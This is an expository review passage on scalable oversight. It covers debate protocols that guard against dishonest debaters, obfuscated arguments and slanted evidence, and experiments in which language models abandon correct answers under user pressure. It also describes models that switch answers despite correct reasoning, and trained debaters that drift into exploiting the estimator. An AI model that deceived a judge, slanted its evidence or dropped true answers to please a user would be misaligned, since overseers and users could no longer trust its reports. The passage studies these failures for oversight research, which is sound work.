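A contradiction picked from ten answers is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than one found in a single unselected answer. The evidence is much stronger if the judge sees all ten answers and the number of conflicts that counts as a contradiction is fixed beforehand. If that number is three, a liar that changes its story only 10% of the time would reach it about 7% of the time. But it would give the same answer the other 90% of the time, and the honest debater could attack that answer. The count has to include every wording the opponent tried. Otherwise, the opponent can cherry-pick questions instead of answers. Counting also only helps with errors that vary between copies. If all ten copies misread an awkward question in the same way, they will agree and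 still misreport what the debater meant.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a more formal version of this repair in 2023, for disputes in which human judgments vary. Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A debater states the probability, say three quarters, that a person would find a clear flaw in a study, instead of asserting that the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks many people and rules for the debater if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, so one dissenting answer doesn't refute the claim. The judge could apply the same test to a debater's own copies by having the debater declare in advance how often they will give a particular answer. The proof requires about 20 million judgments for one dispute, even when the final result is no more sensitive to error than the individual judgments are. A practical version would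 have to use fewer judgments and accept less certainty.

Tolerating small errors, however, lets a debater lean slightly in the same direction every time. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while picking evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked the judge to decide. In their mathematical model, the debater wins about as often as it would without the slant and every statement passes its own check, yet the information the transcript reveals about the side issue can grow with the number of rounds. They propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Chance errors tend to cancel out in the average, which exposes a steady slant. Averaging over 100 rounds can detect a slant about a tenth the size of one detectable in a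 single round, but it gives the judge more work.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination catches a debater that changes its story. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater often doesn't need to change its story, because it can build an argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A standard test quickly shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, it would have to locate a factor, which neither debater can do. If it guesses,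 and the debaters keep dividing the range, they will almost certainly end up arguing about a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

Questioning a frozen copy does not help here, because the claims are clear, every copy will give the same answers, and the dishonest debater has no knowledge of the error that questions could reveal. The judge also can't simply disbelieve every long argument whose opponent says "there is a mistake in here, but I can't find it", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct one.

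Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge might see through this example, since checking the proof behind the standard test is much easier than finding the factors. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in a much smaller class called MA, which removes most of what cross-examination had added in theory. For problems in MA, a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough for a fast judge to check using some random choices.

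One solution is to stop narrowing the dispute. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, one debater writes out the entire argument, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can win, but only if the argument is short enough to write out in full.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to smaller claims, but changes the opponent's task. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true instead of looking for the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgment replaces the estimate. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's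 error if it got the direction right, and loses points if it got the direction wrong.

Suppose the prover offers 100 claims, one of them false, and neither side can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can gain much only by picking the false claim, but a random pick is nearly always a true one, where the estimate was off by one percentage point. The estimator can therefore avoid losing much just by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

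The protocol protects against false arguments more generally than it rewards true ones. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a lying prover from gaining on average, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, a quarter of those results would have to be wrong before the majority changed. So a given chance of error in each study can produce at most four times that chance of error in the conclusion. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, the multiplier is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol will reject such a proof even if it is correct,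 unless the prover can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

How much this solves depends on how many true answers have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original post on obfuscated arguments, and that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. The protocol also drops cross-examination. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments, and then cross-examination,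 without letting obfuscated arguments back in.

The theorem rewards honest behaviour, but training may not produce it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages, and the two models drifted into degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. They blame a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because the model had only about a billion parameters and at most 100 rounds of training, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. Still, the result shows that a correct theorem about incentives doesn't guarantee that a given training run will find the honest strategy.

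### Questioning a single model as an interactive proof

Debate needs an opponent that knows what the debater knows, but a person questioning a chatbot usually has no such opponent to call on. Zhang and colleagues, whose conference-schedule example appeared earlier, treat this situation as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Classical theory assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes, but they allow for a person who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly and an honest model that sometimes gives an inadequate answer.

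Each check that the claim passes adds a fixed amount of evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold and ends the review if any check fails. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but don't count as evidence. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, as when a person tests a matrix multiplication by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and seeing whether the results agree. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a false claim passes each one with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. If the threshold requires five passes, the risk of accepting a false claim is at most about 4%, whatever strategy the model uses.

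But a true claim has to pass the same five checks. If an honest model answers adequately 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting its true claim is (0.98 × 0.95)⁵, or about 70%. Reducing the risk of accepting a false claim to below 1% takes eight checks, which lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one to 56%. More questioning therefore isn't automatically safer, even when every question is fair.

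The kind of check matters more than the number of checks. In the earlier example of 100 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need 299 random draws, each checked perfectly, to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Checking the whole list once would be quicker. Random questioning is efficient when a single error makes many possible checks fail, as in the matrix test.

### A debater that agrees too easily

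All of this theory concerns a strategic witness. Its guarantees have to hold against any strategy the dishonest debater might choose, but it assumes that the honest debater makes only random errors and never gives way to a suggestion. We can therefore learn little from it about a suggestible model.

Freezing the copy gives some protection to a model that tends to give way when challenged, because the copy never sees the later challenges. But a leading question can still influence the copy's answer. Suppose an honest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air, and its opponent asks the copy, "You meant only the ice, didn't you?" Tran's finding that models tend to follow an answer supplied by the user suggests that the copy may well say yes, possibly ten times out of ten. The opponent could then show the judge ten identical answers, and counting conflicts among them wouldn't reveal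 the problem.

A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' report suggested reversing some yes-or-no questions at random, so that one copy gets "Is the animal a dog?" and another gets "Is the animal not a dog?" This was meant to stop a cunning debater from escaping by always answering yes. It should also expose a model that is merely agreeable. If the copies agree that the debater meant only the ice, and also agree that it meant the ice and the air, the judge should disregard both answers.

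## Experiments that challenge a model's correct and incorrect answers

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often a model that isn't hiding anything changes its answer when challenged. The model answers, a script questions the answer, and the model answers again. Philippe Laban and colleagues did this in their 2023 FlipFlop experiment. According to Gupta and colleagues, simply asking "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Those models are now outdated, and the 46% includes both corrections and new mistakes.

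### Bare challenges to two very small models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, measured break and repair rates separately on trivia questions. Their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The researchers challenged each answer with four kinds of scripted message: an expression of doubt, a claim to be an expert, a complaint that the answer was upsetting, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. None of the messages supplied another answer.

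When challenged, Qwen replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected 12.5% of its wrong answers. For Llama, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%. By the break-even formula, such challenges raise a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 24%. On the pool of questions that the experiment drew from, Qwen was right 47% of the time and Llama 56%. Challenging every answer in that pool would lower their accuracy to about 34% and 38%.

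The repair rates are rough, because each is based on 34 wrong answers challenged four times. But even a repair rate of 30% would put the break-even point at about 42%, below both models' unchallenged scores. Llama also withdrew 8.2% of its right answers without settling on another, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. If those withdrawals count as broken answers, Llama's break-even point falls to 21%.

The most damaging challenge differed between the models. Qwen changed 50% of its right answers after plain doubt and 38% after an emotional appeal, while Llama changed 38% after plain doubt and 52% after an emotional appeal. An overseer who finds a wording fairly harmless on one model therefore can't assume the same of another.

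Aamir and Bin Adil also found that a common grading method misses many cases in which a model gives way. The method only searches the reply for the right answer, so when the answer is Mars, it accepts "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus." Using it would have lowered the measured rate of giving way by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

These models look much worse than the adult witnesses at Warwick, who changed wrong answers more often than right ones. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the witnesses faced yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always gave the right one. A model that gives up a wrong answer to a trivia question still has to find the right one among many.

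### Separating the challenge from the supplied answer

A user who writes "No, it's Sydney" both objects to the model's answer and supplies another. Tran separated the two by keeping the model's first answer fixed and varying only the user's next message. The main experiment used 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered 119 questions correctly (59.5%) and 81 incorrectly.

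| The user's next message | Right answers broken (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |
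| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

When the user stated the correct answer, the model corrected 70% of its errors, and adding an accusation raised this only to 80%. Some correct answers also appeared to become incorrect in this condition, but most of those cases were scoring errors. When the user stated a wrong answer, the model changed 65% of its correct answers to incorrect ones. Asking again or agreeing with the model changed very little.

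Tran concludes that models change their answers because of the answer the user supplies, not the user's stance. That holds for repairs, but the third row of the table shows that it doesn't hold for breaks. An objection that offered no alternative answer broke 60% of the right answers and repaired 15% of the wrong ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 20%. The objection changed the model's answers without pushing them towards any particular one, an effect Tran compares to added randomness.

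The pattern held when Tran tried 27 everyday paraphrases of the messages. Those that supplied no answer repaired errors on an average of 2.6% of all the questions, compared with 27.5% for those that supplied the right answer. Hedging also made little difference. "I think it's", followed by the right answer, repaired errors on 29.5% of the questions, while "I think you might be off" did so on 4.5%. Across the other models and question sets, supplying the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

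The model accepted both true and false answers from the user, but not always at similar rates. When the user simply stated an answer that differed from the model's, Qwen accepted 70% of true answers and 65% of false ones, if we count every right answer that turned wrong as an acceptance. Acceptance would therefore give an overseer almost no evidence that a proposed answer was true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. When the user also said that the model's first answer was wrong, the rates were 80% and 25%, and the ratio rose to about 3. It isn't clear why telling the model it was wrong would make it more selective.

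Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, was much more selective. It started with about 140 right answers out of 200. It changed 8 of them to wrong ones after an accusation that supplied a false answer, and corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors after an accusation that supplied the true answer. The share of errors it corrected was therefore about 15 times the share of right answers it lost. Phi-4 adopted true answers as readily as Qwen did, but was far less likely to adopt false ones.

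### Errors that survive another question

Qwen corrected none of its 81 errors when asked again, so Tran tried other methods. With continued asking, Qwen had corrected one error by the next turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. It corrected none in a new chat. When given the right answer, it corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording, and usually copied the supplied answer word for word.

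Two features of the experiment may make the errors look slightly harder to correct than they are. First, the main re-asking message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. With a shorter message, "Again, briefly", which lacked that instruction, the models corrected four errors but also changed 12 right answers to wrong ones. Second, Tran had the models always choose the most probable next word, so asking the same question in a new chat would normally produce the same answer. A new chat with some randomness in word choice would be a fairer test of whether a model can find the answer by itself.

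Tran also invited Qwen to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, which corrected no errors but was still useful. Qwen abstained on 94% of the 81 persistent errors, but also on 62% of the 114 questions it had answered correctly twice. That left about 5 questions from the first group and 43 from the second. An overseer who trusted all of Qwen's original answers to these questions would have been right about 59% of the time. Trusting only the answers to questions on which Qwen didn't abstain would raise this to about 90%, but the overseer would have to discard most of the right answers.

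An overseer who doesn't know the answer might show the model a document instead. Tran used a keyword search to find a relevant sentence for each question and gave it to four models. The best-matching sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for the best-matching sentence that didn't. Sentences without the answer also overturned 22% to 70% of correct answers, depending on the model. Evidence that is on topic but lacks the answer can therefore do as much damage as an objection, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer will have trouble telling whether a sentence contains it.

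Tran committed to an analysis plan, then repeated the tests of persistent errors on more questions and on other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Under the planned scoring, each message that did not include an answer corrected less than 15% of the errors on every model. A different scoring method raised the figure to exactly 15% in one case.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Tran tested no commercial model. Tran also asked for short answers, without prompting the models to work through the problems. On school mathematics, where a model can recompute its answer, "Try again" corrected 10% of the errors that remained after one re-ask, and supplying the right answer corrected 44%. An earlier experiment on reply length suggested that a model with more room to reason could do better.

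### Two flaws in a sycophancy benchmark

Whether a challenge names an answer can affect results enough to distort a comparison that overlooks it. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, reported that models yielded more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. On mathematics questions, the rates were 61.75% and 56.52% respectively, and SycEval attributed the difference to timing.

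Gupta and colleagues noticed that SycEval's early objections had to name an answer, because the model had not yet given one, while the two mildest later objections named none. They tested small open models with a later objection that did name an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, early objections moved the models less than later ones in three of five comparisons, the opposite of what SycEval had reported. The other two comparisons both used Qwen3-4B, and in one the difference was not statistically significant.

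The second flaw is that SycEval put an instruction to reply concisely inside the objection. Moving the same instruction to the original question made Llama-3.1-8B give way 5 percentage points less often but had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's improvement came from keeping more of its correct answers. It abandoned 42.8% of them instead of 54.7%, while it corrected wrong answers about as often as before.

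The audit contradicts SycEval's explanation of its timing result but supports its more basic finding, since the audited models changed their answers in response to objections of every strength. Gupta and colleagues can't determine how much of SycEval's original difference came from naming, because they did not test commercial models, as SycEval did.

Their separate figures for right and wrong answers also differ widely between small models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-3B followed a false answer from the user 43.5% of the time and a true one 77.8% of the time. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 1.0% and 42.4%, so when it accepted a correction, the correction was very probably right. Its resistance didn't carry over to questions without listed options, where a plain objection made it give way 35.6% of the time. An overseer who measured its break rate only on multiple-choice questions would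 badly underestimate the rate on other questions.

### Where capitulation enters in training

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They usually then train it on people's preferences, as in RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions from five families of models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that the model gave each option.

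Their measure of how firmly a model holds an answer is its lead over the option that the user suggests:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is ln(80/10), or about 2.1, so a push of 3 makes the model switch. If the probabilities are 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6, and the model keeps its answer after the same push.

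When the suggestion came before the question, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold, so whether an answer changed depended mostly on the lead. Training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20 but improved accuracy much less. A finished model may thus change its answer less often than its base model even though the suggestion pushes it just as strongly. The larger lead also makes its wrong answers harder to correct. *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenged only initially correct answers, similarly concludes that the share of changed answers partly reflects how strongly the model favored its answer at the outset.

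Claims placed before a question already influenced base models, and the ranking of speakers by influence was much the same as in the finished models. Even "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. An overseer who mentions a possible answer without endorsing it may therefore still bias the model toward that answer.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models usually kept their correct answers, and almost always kept the firmest ones. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. Most released versions abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers. For the firmest correct answers, the share abandoned ranged from 6% to 52% across the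 released versions.

Training that rewards agreement can't be the whole explanation, because capitulation appeared before that stage began. In the Tülu-3 family, it peaked after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it increased at every stage. Models could learn the habit from example conversations in which an assistant apologises and corrects itself, but Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of the training caused it.

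Naming a wrong answer again swayed the models more than expressing doubt did. When the user responded with "I think the answer is B", the versions with further training switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. Placing the same sentence before the question moved them to the wrong option on only 12% to 52%. OLMo-2 gave up even its firmest answers every time, and the released Llama and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. The released Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter, so training a model to converse doesn't inevitably make it yield this way.

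These models answered with a single letter, without a chance to reason first. Base models are also hard to test in conversation. One of the four in this experiment stopped giving letters at the second turn, and other researchers have found small base models that abandon about half their answers under a bare challenge. The finding that capitulation begins during fine-tuning is therefore better supported for the stages after the base model than for the comparison with the base model.

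### Reasoning models under repeated pressure

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to check an objection. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine of these models on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the user made eight different challenges in random order. GPT-OSS-120B switched to a wrong answer at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had first answered correctly (5%). Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine, but it switched on 347 of 664 (52%).

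Most often, a model that gave way stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right answer. The answer an overseer gets therefore depends partly on when the questioning stops. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, and claiming expertise was the least effective overall. The experiment included challenges only to right answers, so it can't show whether equally persistent challenges would have corrected wrong ones.

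In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman examined what reasoning models wrote just before they gave in to a user's challenge. One question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and Qwen3-32B correctly answered that it is between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that its choice had been right, but then gave the user a different answer.

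On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B abandoned 67 initially correct answers when challenged, and in 34 of those cases its reasoning still reached the right answer when its reply first turned wrong. With reasoning switched off, it abandoned 179, and its working was still right in 23. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between working and answer, but its larger effect appears to have been preventing failures. With reasoning on, cases in which the working was wrong or unclear fell from 156 to 33, while cases in which only the answer was wrong rose from 23 to 34. A second set of questions showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

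Another model, GPT-4o, read 100 of the passages in which the reasoning had apparently stayed right. It agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. An overseer who can read the reasoning could therefore treat a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer as a warning. But automatically rewriting the answer to match the reasoning worked badly. On one set of questions, it made a correct answer wrong in 56% of the cases where it intervened and corrected a wrong one in 13%. After several challenges, the reasoning contains the user's wrong suggestion, and the rewritten answer often repeated it. There is little evidence from other models, with only 9 to 21 failures for each combination of model and question set.

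AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often face similar requests to reconsider. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested such requests on six older chat models, though they had no tools and no larger task. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and were then asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." They changed between 4% and 11% of their judgments. Jittham didn't repeat the conversation without the challenge, so some of those judgments might have changed anyway.

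When the user instead asserted the opposite verdict, the models changed 15.5% to 34% of their judgments. On average, 19.4% of all judgments went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. These shifts should have lowered accuracy on a two-way question by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3, so the shifts and the reported fall can't both describe the same set of first answers. Both show that accuracy fell, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

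### Leading commercial models

Late in 2026, two studies tested much more capable models, and the best of them almost never gave in. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support many bridges and roofs. In a separate conversation, a student presented a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct work between 1.6% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the model. The leading models almost always confirmed the work, but skill at solving the problems only partly predicted which models would do so.

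The student said that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, which would be good evidence of a mistake if it were true. The student also asked where the mistake was, which presupposes that there is one. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about the same correct work in neutral terms, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. When asked neutrally about work that did contain errors, every model found at least 90% of them.

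A challenge may not improve a model's accuracy even if the break rate is very low. The most accurate model in the benchmark solved 97% of the problems. If a model that accurate broke only 1.6% of its right answers, it would have to repair more than half of its wrong ones for its overall accuracy to rise.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, mostly on short moral stories. The models judged whether an action was wrong or acceptable, so the experiment measured changes in verdict, not accuracy. On average, the models that changed their verdicts most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that changed them most when a user only expressed doubt. A fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38 percentage points more often than the same conversation without it, while mild doubt added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku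 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Neither kind of pressure shifted Opus 5's verdicts, even on stories where it gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly.

Commercial models also respond differently to a challenge than to a supplied answer, but the supplied answer is not always more powerful. The stories allowed only two verdicts, so doubting one amounted to suggesting the other. This might make doubt look stronger than it would be on an open question, but it can't explain why the models differed so much.

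Pressure moved the models nearly 40 points more on stories where their own answers varied when they were asked repeatedly than on stories where they always gave the same answer. But consistent answers were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

Huang and Zhang also challenged verdicts that a model gave only occasionally when asked the same question many times. Nine of the ten models compared readily returned to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user said. If factual questions work the same way, a challenge will tend to correct occasional errors but not those the model makes every time. That would be consistent with Tran's experiment, where most persistent errors changed only when the user supplied the answer.

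A longer argument can change the answers of models that do well under direct questions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with each of 13 assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They counted the topics on which an assistant agreed with the user whichever side the user took. The median assistant did so on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued over five turns. Most topics were matters of opinion, but six had a scientific consensus. The assistants mostly kept to the consensus under direct questions, but some abandoned it on vaccines, climate change or evolution when the user argued against it.

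Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates in that experiment, siding with the user on 5% of topics under direct questions and 8% under argument. Yet in Huang and Zhang's comparison, it changed its answers in response to mild doubt more than any other model. A model that argues back well may still drop its answer when someone asks whether it is sure.

Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected its own mistakes, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any new working. Adding a written derivation to the model's earlier answer could make the model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. An overseer therefore needs more than a break rate near zero, because the model must also change its answer when it has made a mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures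 the two separately, by challenging right answers without new information and giving the model relevant evidence when its answer is wrong. It warns that training a model to resist unsupported challenges can make it worse at responding to evidence.

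## Questions from a second model that look for contradictions

An overseer can also test an answer without trying to change it. If a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, the overseer can ask it related questions and check whether the replies fit the claim. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) took this idea from courtroom cross-examination and had a second model, the examiner, ask the questions. They expected false claims to contradict the model's other statements more often than true claims would.

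The examiner receives the claim with instructions to check it, and writes some questions. The examined model answers them one at a time. A script then asks the examiner whether it has follow-up questions, and the questioning continues until the examiner has none or reaches five turns. The examiner must then rule that the claim is correct or incorrect. In 9% to 15% of examinations it gave no clear ruling, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

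In the Hera example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has anything to do with marriage, and whether any other gods do. The model answered that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and that Hera, Zeus's wife, is the goddess of marriage. When asked for more about Hymenaeus, it again described him as the god of marriage. The examiner ruled the original claim incorrect.

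The examiner never said that the claim was wrong, and the model never withdrew it. The examiner uses the replies as evidence about the original claim, so unlike an overseer who asks "Are you sure?", it doesn't need the model to change its answer or agree. Like a judge in debate, it should be evaluated by how many false claims it accepts and how many true ones it rejects.

### What the 2023 experiments found

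In most of the experiments, one model played both parts under different instructions. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: LAMA (mostly fill-in-the-blank facts), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (questions from real users) and PopQA (facts, often about obscure subjects). The table shows precision (the share of rejected claims that were false) and recall (the share of false claims that the examiner rejected) for ChatGPT examining itself. A majority of three examinations decided each verdict. For comparison, the table includes two simpler methods: asking the model whether it was sure, and telling it beforehand to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't.

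| Benchmark | Claims that were false | Examiner: precision / recall | "Are you sure?": precision / recall | "I don't know": precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 87% / 76% | 82% / 25% | 49% / 52% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 85% / 81% | 80% / 18% | 49% / 67% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 82% / 76% | 85% / 29% | 63% / 61% |
| PopQA | 54% | 87% / 84% | 78% / 36% | 70% / 61% |

The researchers also tried two other baselines with GPT-3. One gave the model worked examples of when to say "don't know", and the other rejected any claim to which the model had assigned a low probability. The probability method caught more false claims than the examiner on two benchmarks, but its precision was only 39% to 61%. All these scores are out of date because developers replaced the models long ago.

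Precision was the same on LAMA and PopQA even though far fewer LAMA claims were false to begin with, so a rejection was much stronger evidence of error on LAMA. Based on the figures in the table, the examiner wrongly rejected about 3% of true claims on LAMA and 15% on PopQA, which gives likelihood ratios of about 27 and 6. By the same calculation, ChatGPT's admission on LAMA that it wasn't sure had a ratio of about 20, making it nearly as good a sign of error as a rejection. But ChatGPT admitted doubt about only a quarter of its false claims.

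Cohen and colleagues credit much of their method's success to the follow-up questions, but they compared one examination without follow-ups to the majority verdict of three examinations with them. Compared with a single full examination, dropping the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's combined precision and recall score by about four points on PopQA and by a point or less on the other benchmarks. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from examining the claim three times.

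The researchers also had the models make deliberately false claims. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these, compared with 76% to 84% of its ordinary mistakes. This is consistent with the examined model often knowing the right answer and giving it when questioned. But the model had no reason to defend the false claim, so the result is little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive. Lie detectors that use follow-up questions have to handle that harder case.

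### Later consistency checks

In *LM vs LM*, the examined model can see its claim and its earlier replies, so it could stay consistent with them without knowing whether they are true. Later methods mostly replace the conversation with separate questions. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, turns each into a question, and asks the same model or another one. If a model has written that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, but lists 2022 instead of 2006 when asked for the years, the method flags 2006. On two small open models, this method ranked first or second among those compared on every dataset.

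Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, also present their method as cross-examination, although it repeats the same question. They put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as one about tourists visiting a castle, and compare 30 answers given with such sentences to 30 given without. The less the answers change, the higher the consistency score. They measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Averaged over 16 models, the AUROC was 0.92 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.82 on short factual questions, but only 0.60 on high-school statistics.

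Newer models answered those same statistics questions more consistently, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the models are more credible. But the trend is weak evidence of credibility, because consistency on that benchmark identified correct answers little better than guessing would.

An examiner will now find fewer contradictions in the most capable models, though consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about kidney disease, a hidden-role game and the results of social science experiments. They prompted each model in 16 ways for each case, sometimes for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet. From some of the replies they inferred a single number, the model's apparent degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. This worked well for the strongest models and much less well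 for weaker ones. The strongest models were also much less likely to contradict themselves when the framing changed, for example by calling an event likely and then refusing a favourable bet on it.

### Interviewing a model about its training data

Consistent answers can also be evidence of what was in a model's training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests whether that data contained information about a particular person or organisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. The method gives the model a name and some clues, asks who the person is in several different ways, and compares the replies, so it doesn't rely on the model admitting anything. A model trained on information about the person should keep returning to the same facts, while one that wasn't should give replies that vary.

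The basic prompt follows the Scharff technique, in which an interviewer lays out some of what is known and leaves gaps for the other person to fill. The five variations on the prompt borrow from four other approaches. In the PEACE framework, interviewers ask for a free account before checking details. The Cognitive Interview helps witnesses remember, and Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) controls when the interviewer reveals what is already known. Interviewers using the Reid technique seek confessions, sometimes with false evidence, and critics say it risks producing false confessions. Zhu and Yang also list the NICHD protocol, which favours open questions for interviewing children, but none of the five variations explicitly draws on it.

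The accuracy figures below are for names of people. Each figure is the average of the share of known names and the share of unknown names that the method classified correctly, using the best result from four ways of classifying the replies.

| What varies | Interviewing idea | OpenLLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the replies | Interview witnesses separately (PEACE) | 91.5% | 82.5% |
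| Order of the clues | Recall events in another order (Cognitive Interview); vary the order of evidence (SUE) | 93.0% | 88.3% |
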